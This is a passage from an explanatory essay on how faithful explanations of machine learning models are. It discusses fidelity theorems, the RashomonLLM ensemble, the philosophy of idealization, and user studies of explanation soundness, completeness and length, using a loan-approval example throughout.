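The true model's own loss changes by at most λ times the largest possible loss.

Li measures loss against real outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to disagreement with a model. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the loan model on half of the applicants who have been bankrupt and on 1% of the others. If 2% of applicants have been bankrupt, the two disagree on about 2% of all applicants. If a recession then replaces a tenth of the usual applicants with ones who have been bankrupt, disagreement rises to 6.8%, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed.

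Li calls such a shift modest, and 90% of the applicants do come from the same population as before, but the share of bankrupt applicants has risen from 2% to 11.8%. The theorem also assumes that a bad region exists. If an explanation is never off by more than 0.0001, no shift can make its error large. Even when there is a bad region, the theorem provides no way to find it.

Li concludes that people should use many explanations instead of one. In the proposed system, RashomonLLM, one language model agent writes rules that explain the data, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the rules when predictions are wrong. The system repeats this with different prompts and randomly hides a fifth of the features in each round. It then splits the explanations into separate claims and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

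Li measures faithfulness by how much accuracy falls when a highly ranked feature is deleted. On click records from a Chinese live-streaming service, combining 50 explanations instead of using one increased this drop from 0.251 to 0.273 and raised accuracy from 75.5% to 77.1%. Using 100 explanations brought no further improvement. Accuracy was only 71.1% when Li replaced the explanations with irrelevant text of the same length, so their content seems to affect the predictions.

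Li also tested the system on artificial credit scores calculated from a known formula with four features. The system's ranking of the features had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking, compared with 0.71 for SHAP. But SHAP was explaining trained models, which may have weighted the features differently from the formula. Li defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships in the data, so this result is weak evidence about soundness, which concerns the model.

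The combined explanation is itself a single explanation, so the theorem applies to it. Li replies that the region where it is wrong shrinks as the set grows, because the explanations are independent. If 50 explanations were each wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would be wrong in well under 1% of cases. But explanations that the same language model writes from the same data may well share mistakes, especially about rare cases such as bankruptcies, and a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most of them share. Performance fell only slightly when Li checked it on later data and with a more realistic share of clicks, but Li used neither check to look for the inputs on which the combined explanation was worst.

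### What a report of fidelity should state

A fidelity score means little unless its readers know how the researcher obtained it. They need at least four facts.

- The inputs, including where they came from and whether the researcher also used them to fit the explanation. For local explanations, *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends stating the neighbourhood and the share of test cases with an acceptable fit.
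- The error measure. If the test removes features, this includes what replaced them and whether anyone retrained the model.
- The size of the explanation, counted in the same way for every method in the comparison.
- The worst region found, its error, and how many of the inputs fall in it.

The bank might report that a tree with 16 end points made the same decision as the model for 94% of 5,000 new applicants, but for only 71% of the 100 who had been bankrupt. Because that group is so small, the 71% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If the bank found the group by searching through many groups for the lowest figure, the 71% is probably somewhat too low by chance, so the bank should measure it again on applicants not used in the search.

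## Can people learn from an explanation that is partly false?

A surrogate that makes the same decision as the bank's model for 94% of applicants is wrong about the other 6%, but people may still learn something about the model from it. Whether they do depends on what counts as understanding, which philosophers debate, and on how people use explanations, which researchers have tested in experiments.

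### Useful falsehoods in science

Physics students learn the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and amount. The law assumes that molecules are tiny elastic spheres that never attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but the law still works well at low pressure. For carbon dioxide at 27 °C and about atmospheric pressure, it agrees to within half a percent with the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of the molecules. If the gas is compressed to a fiftieth of that volume at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25% too high by the same comparison.

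Philosophers call a deliberate misrepresentation of this kind an *idealization*. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik argue that even idealizations that are far from the truth can help people understand the world. One of Potochnik's examples is vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to bats that failed to find a meal. A standard model of how this behaviour evolved assumes that the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove the effects of chance and genetic mixing, which makes it easier to see that a bat that shares does better in the long run.

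*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) applies this argument to machine learning. Critics such as Rudin object that a post hoc explanation computes a different function from the model and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they prevent understanding, because the ideal gas law has the same two faults. LIME's formula is simple enough to follow, and its zero weights for most features show that those features make little difference to the output being explained. The formula also ignores large changes to the input, which an applicant is less likely to be able to make.

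Fleisher acknowledges that a false model can be simple too, so these benefits don't prove that an explanation is a good idealization. People should judge it as they would a scientific model, for instance by checking whether its predictions come true. LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same output, and Fleisher accepts that successful uses may still be rare. So the argument shows that a partly false explanation can give understanding, but not that existing ones usually do. However, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), some philosophers hold that only true explanations provide understanding, others accept distorted or false accounts, and there is no consensus about which view suits AI.

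### Knowing where the falsehood lies

Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it departs from the truth. An engineer, for example, knows not to use it at high pressure. Most people who receive explanations of machine learning models have no such knowledge. A bankrupt applicant who reads the bank's surrogate has no way of knowing that it often fails for people who have been bankrupt.

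Whether an idealization is acceptable also depends on what it distorts. Sullivan uses philosopher Michael Strevens's account, in which an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the result. At low pressure, attraction between molecules makes almost no difference, so leaving it out is harmless. Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 nitrogen pollution model by RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the model later had to be changed.

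Sullivan suggests ways to test whether an explanation meets this condition. A strict test requires the explanation to give the same output as the model for every input, and LIME and SHAP fail it. Another test takes one decision at a time, removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and checks whether the decision stays the same. If an explanation of a refusal leaves out savings, but the model would have approved the applicant with that feature removed, the explanation fails because savings affected the decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that used this one-decision test, although the sufficiency measure, which keeps only the listed features, comes close to it.

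### Soundness and completeness in a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately to see how each affected what people learned. They built a program that recommended songs to 17 people with no background in computer science. Each participant named five artists. The program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 listeners with the most similar tastes, found 20 other artists those listeners played, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists.

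The participants listened to up to eight songs while reading explanations on paper, and after each song they said why they thought the program had chosen it. The explanations came in four versions.

| Soundness | Completeness | Participants | Account of why the program chose the song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
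| Medium | Medium | 5 | One tree trained to copy all 100 | 10 | No |
| High | Low | 4 | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | 4 | One question about one feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes |

Every version except the third also showed the program's confidence. Kulesza and colleagues measured understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements each person made about the program from the number of correct ones, then converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

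Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to offer the best balance, but most people who saw it scored among the lowest. The best score was 8.4, and three of the four highest scores came from people who saw the version high in both soundness and completeness. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average, while the group with high soundness and low completeness was among the worst. They concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness.

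Other measures gave similar results. On average, people who saw the more complete versions made 5.5 correct mentions of features that the program used, compared with 4.3 for the others, and 4.6 mentions of features that it did not use, compared with 6.3. Understanding of how the program chose artists rose with completeness but fell with soundness. The pages about the real trees may have distracted people from the rest, since their readers looked at the overview of the process about half as often as readers of the low-soundness version did. People who read the pages about the real trees also expressed uncertainty or asked for more details roughly twice as often as the other participants.

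Low soundness had its own drawbacks. The readers who saw only one feature per song reported more mental effort and trusted the explanations less. One said of loudness, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". The three lowest trust ratings in the study came from this group. They rightly doubted that their explanations were accurate, but they also rated them as incomplete, although they had received as many kinds of information as anyone. Even so, on whether the explanations were worth the effort, they were more than three times as positive as the groups with medium or low completeness.

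The study had four or five people in each group, too few to show how large any of these effects are. Its scoring also depends partly on soundness. Anyone who believed the medium version and said that the program followed a single path through one tree was incorrect, because the program used 100 trees. Only the most complete versions had an overview, which could account for much of their advantage. The study is reasonable evidence that leaving out the overall process hurts understanding, but weaker evidence that false statements do little harm, because the best scores came from explanations that were both sound and complete.

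### Short and long explanations that are all true

Larger experiments have varied the length of an explanation without making any of it false. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the experiment presented the model.

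The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best. Judging from the reported test statistics, their errors were about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than the other groups', which is a large effect. People who saw all eight weights guessed worse than even those who saw no weights, so an entirely true explanation made the model harder to predict when it was too long.

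Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although both groups would have done better by copying it. The model also badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because of the large weight on bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

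The weights probably distracted people from the unusual combination of rooms. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw anything about the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, at nearly 0.4 standard deviations, but not among those who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suggest warning people about unusual cases and hiding a model's weights until someone asks for them. They tested only laypeople and one kind of model, so specialists who know what to look for might benefit more from seeing the weights.

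In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which kind of length makes an explanation harder to use. They wrote sets of rules describing which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their conditions, mainly by passing practice questions. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change whether the food or medicine suited it.

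People took about one second longer to answer correctly for each extra line in a set of rules, and about six seconds longer for each extra concept that the rules defined and then used. Adding concepts was the only increase in complexity that had a statistically significant effect in both the food and the medicine versions. Readers also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined on a separate line than when it was spelled out wherever it was needed. An explanation with fewer rules can therefore take longer to use if its rules depend on new terms.

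None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that long explanations are safe, because the analysis left out more than half of the recruits, and those who made mistakes with rules were the most likely to be left out. The type of question mattered more. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter or a fifth as high when people had to work out the effect of a change as when they had to predict a recommendation. Applicants who want to know how to get a loan have to work out the effect of a change.

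More recent research also distinguishes the size of an explanation from the effort of using it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that cognitive simplicity matters, not computational simplicity, and that a linear model with convoluted features can be more opaque than a deep network. According to its full title, people can accurately predict complex algorithms that are "available, compact, and aligned". The logistic models that the JPMorgan specialists misread had only two weights but were still hard to use.

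### False explanations that people trust

The readers in the music study distrusted the false explanation because it looked odd, but a false explanation can also look sensible. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with specialists in the field where the model would be used. They showed that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs without revealing the model's biases, and that such explanations can lead specialists to trust a model they should not trust.

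Correlated features make this possible, as they did for the surrogate built on postcode. Suppose a model refuses every foreign national and approves every citizen, and that 90% of the foreign nationals and 10% of the citizens have been in their jobs for less than two years. The rule "refuse anyone who has been in their job for less than two years" then matches the model's decisions for 90% of applicants. A lending officer might well approve of this rule, although the model doesn't use employment at all. Telling the officer that the rule has a fidelity of 90% would probably mislead them further, because it sounds like evidence that the model uses the rule.

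A developer can also mislead people deliberately. Sullivan cites research from 2020 that made LIME and SHAP hide the feature with the most influence on a model's decisions. A bank that wanted to conceal its use of nationality could use a well-known method to produce a false explanation instead of writing one itself.

Asking people which explanation they prefer would not reveal whether an explanation is partly false. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews, warns that users may find explanations that are faithful to the model opaque or arbitrary. They may prefer explanations that resemble the ones people give each other, even if these have little to do with what the model did. The study recommends explanations that are deliberately incomplete and suited to a particular use. This is sensible as long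 as the explanations only leave things out and what they do include is true.

### The best explanation depends on the task

The same explanation can help with one question and mislead on another. Suppose a model's score is x + 0.1 sin(40x) for x between 0 and 1, which is a steady upward trend with small, rapid oscillations. A straight line fitted over the whole range describes the trend well, with an R² of about 0.94. However, the model's slope varies from −3 to 5 across inputs, and it is negative for about two inputs in five, where the line wrongly implies that a slight increase in x would raise the score.

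Someone who wants to know what happens if x rises by 0.5 should use the trend, because the oscillations can change the result by at most 0.2, which is too little to reverse the direction of the change. The local slope at the person's own input would often give the wrong answer. For a rise of 0.01, the local slope is usually right and the trend is often wrong.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown et al., 2024) used a function of this kind in one experiment, which compared four types of attribution. *Faithful* attributions matched the model as closely as possible near each input. *Robust* attributions hardly changed between similar inputs, so they captured the trend and ignored the oscillations. *Sparse* attributions gave some features a weight of zero, and the fourth type was both sparse and robust.

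They first ran the tasks on simulated users (small decision trees), then tested the resulting predictions on people. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, studied ten examples and answered 30 questions about imaginary aliens. The table shows the results for three tasks without time pressure.

| Task | Best explanations in the simulation | Result for all participants | Result for the better-performing half |
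|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the model used a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three | The same |
| Decide whether a change would raise or lower the output | Robust | Robust beat only sparse | Robust beat the other three |
| Predict the output | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat only sparse and robust combined | Faithful beat both robust kinds |

The first result is the most convincing. The forbidden feature sometimes had a weight of only 0.05, and an explanation that rounds this down to zero hides what the reader is looking for. The second task used the trend-and-oscillation function, and people did best with the robust explanations. But some of them did well by ignoring the explanations and working out the pattern from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, which may be part of why the robust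 explanations helped.

In the simulation, sparse explanations were best for predicting the output when users could take in only a few features. The study used time pressure to limit people in the same way, and found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation across all participants. Among the better-performing half, sparse explanations beat faithful ones, and faithful ones did no better than the two robust kinds. This fits the idea that people with little time need shorter explanations, but doesn't establish it.

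The groups were small, with a median of ten people. Of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted, 7 appeared in the full sample and 13 in the better-performing half. Selecting the best performers after the test makes the second result less reliable. The study also used functions and questions chosen because they were likely to reveal differences.

The results also do not show that people learned more from falsehoods. The study measures fidelity close to the input, so the robust explanations score as less faithful. But the trend is the more accurate description over a wide range, and people needed that range to answer questions about large changes. A bank could make either explanation sound by stating how large a change it covers.

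### Which uses need soundness most

Checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature is the most demanding use of an explanation, because the explanation must be sound and also complete enough to include any influence of that feature, however small. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is nearly useless for this, as the example about foreign nationals shows. If the bank can run its model, the auditor would do better to change the nationality on many applications and count how often the decision changes.

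People contesting a decision also need a true explanation, but it can be less complete. Fleisher, who defends idealizations in general, holds that the reasons given to an applicant must be true. If a bank says it refused a loan because of low income when the real reason was something else, it has not respected the applicant's right to an explanation. The applicant might spend months trying to earn more, or fail to challenge an error in the record of missed payments. The bank may leave out minor factors, as long as it doesn't imply that the list is complete or omit something that would give grounds for a challenge.

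Debugging can tolerate more falsehood because developers can test what an explanation suggests. If an explanation names ten possible faults and four do not exist, developers waste time on four tests but still find six faults. Sullivan suggests that a standard that holds only with high probability could be appropriate here, while users who want the actual reason for a decision may need more. Omissions are more dangerous for developers than false suggestions, because developers are unlikely to test for a fault that no explanation has suggested.

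People who want to learn a model's general pattern need strict accuracy least, so the comparison with the ideal gas law fits them best. "Scores rise with income and fall with missed payments" can be useful to a new lending officer even if it is false for some applicants. But the officer also needs to know where the pattern fails, just as someone using the gas law needs to know that it fails at high pressure. Adding a warning such as "this often fails for people who have been bankrupt" makes the statement longer but also makes it true.

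Scientists often want to learn about the world rather than the model, and even a perfectly sound explanation is not enough for that. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that accuracy tests compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, while tests of an explanation compare the explanation with the model. Neither kind of test shows that the model reaches its outputs the way nature produces the outcomes.

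A model might predict a disease perfectly from a symptom. A sound explanation would show that the model relies on the symptom, but treating the symptom might not affect the disease. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of such models can contribute hypotheses about how the world works if other evidence supports them. To find out whether a hypothesis is true, scientists still need independent theory, evidence from systems they already understand, or experiments on the phenomenon itself.
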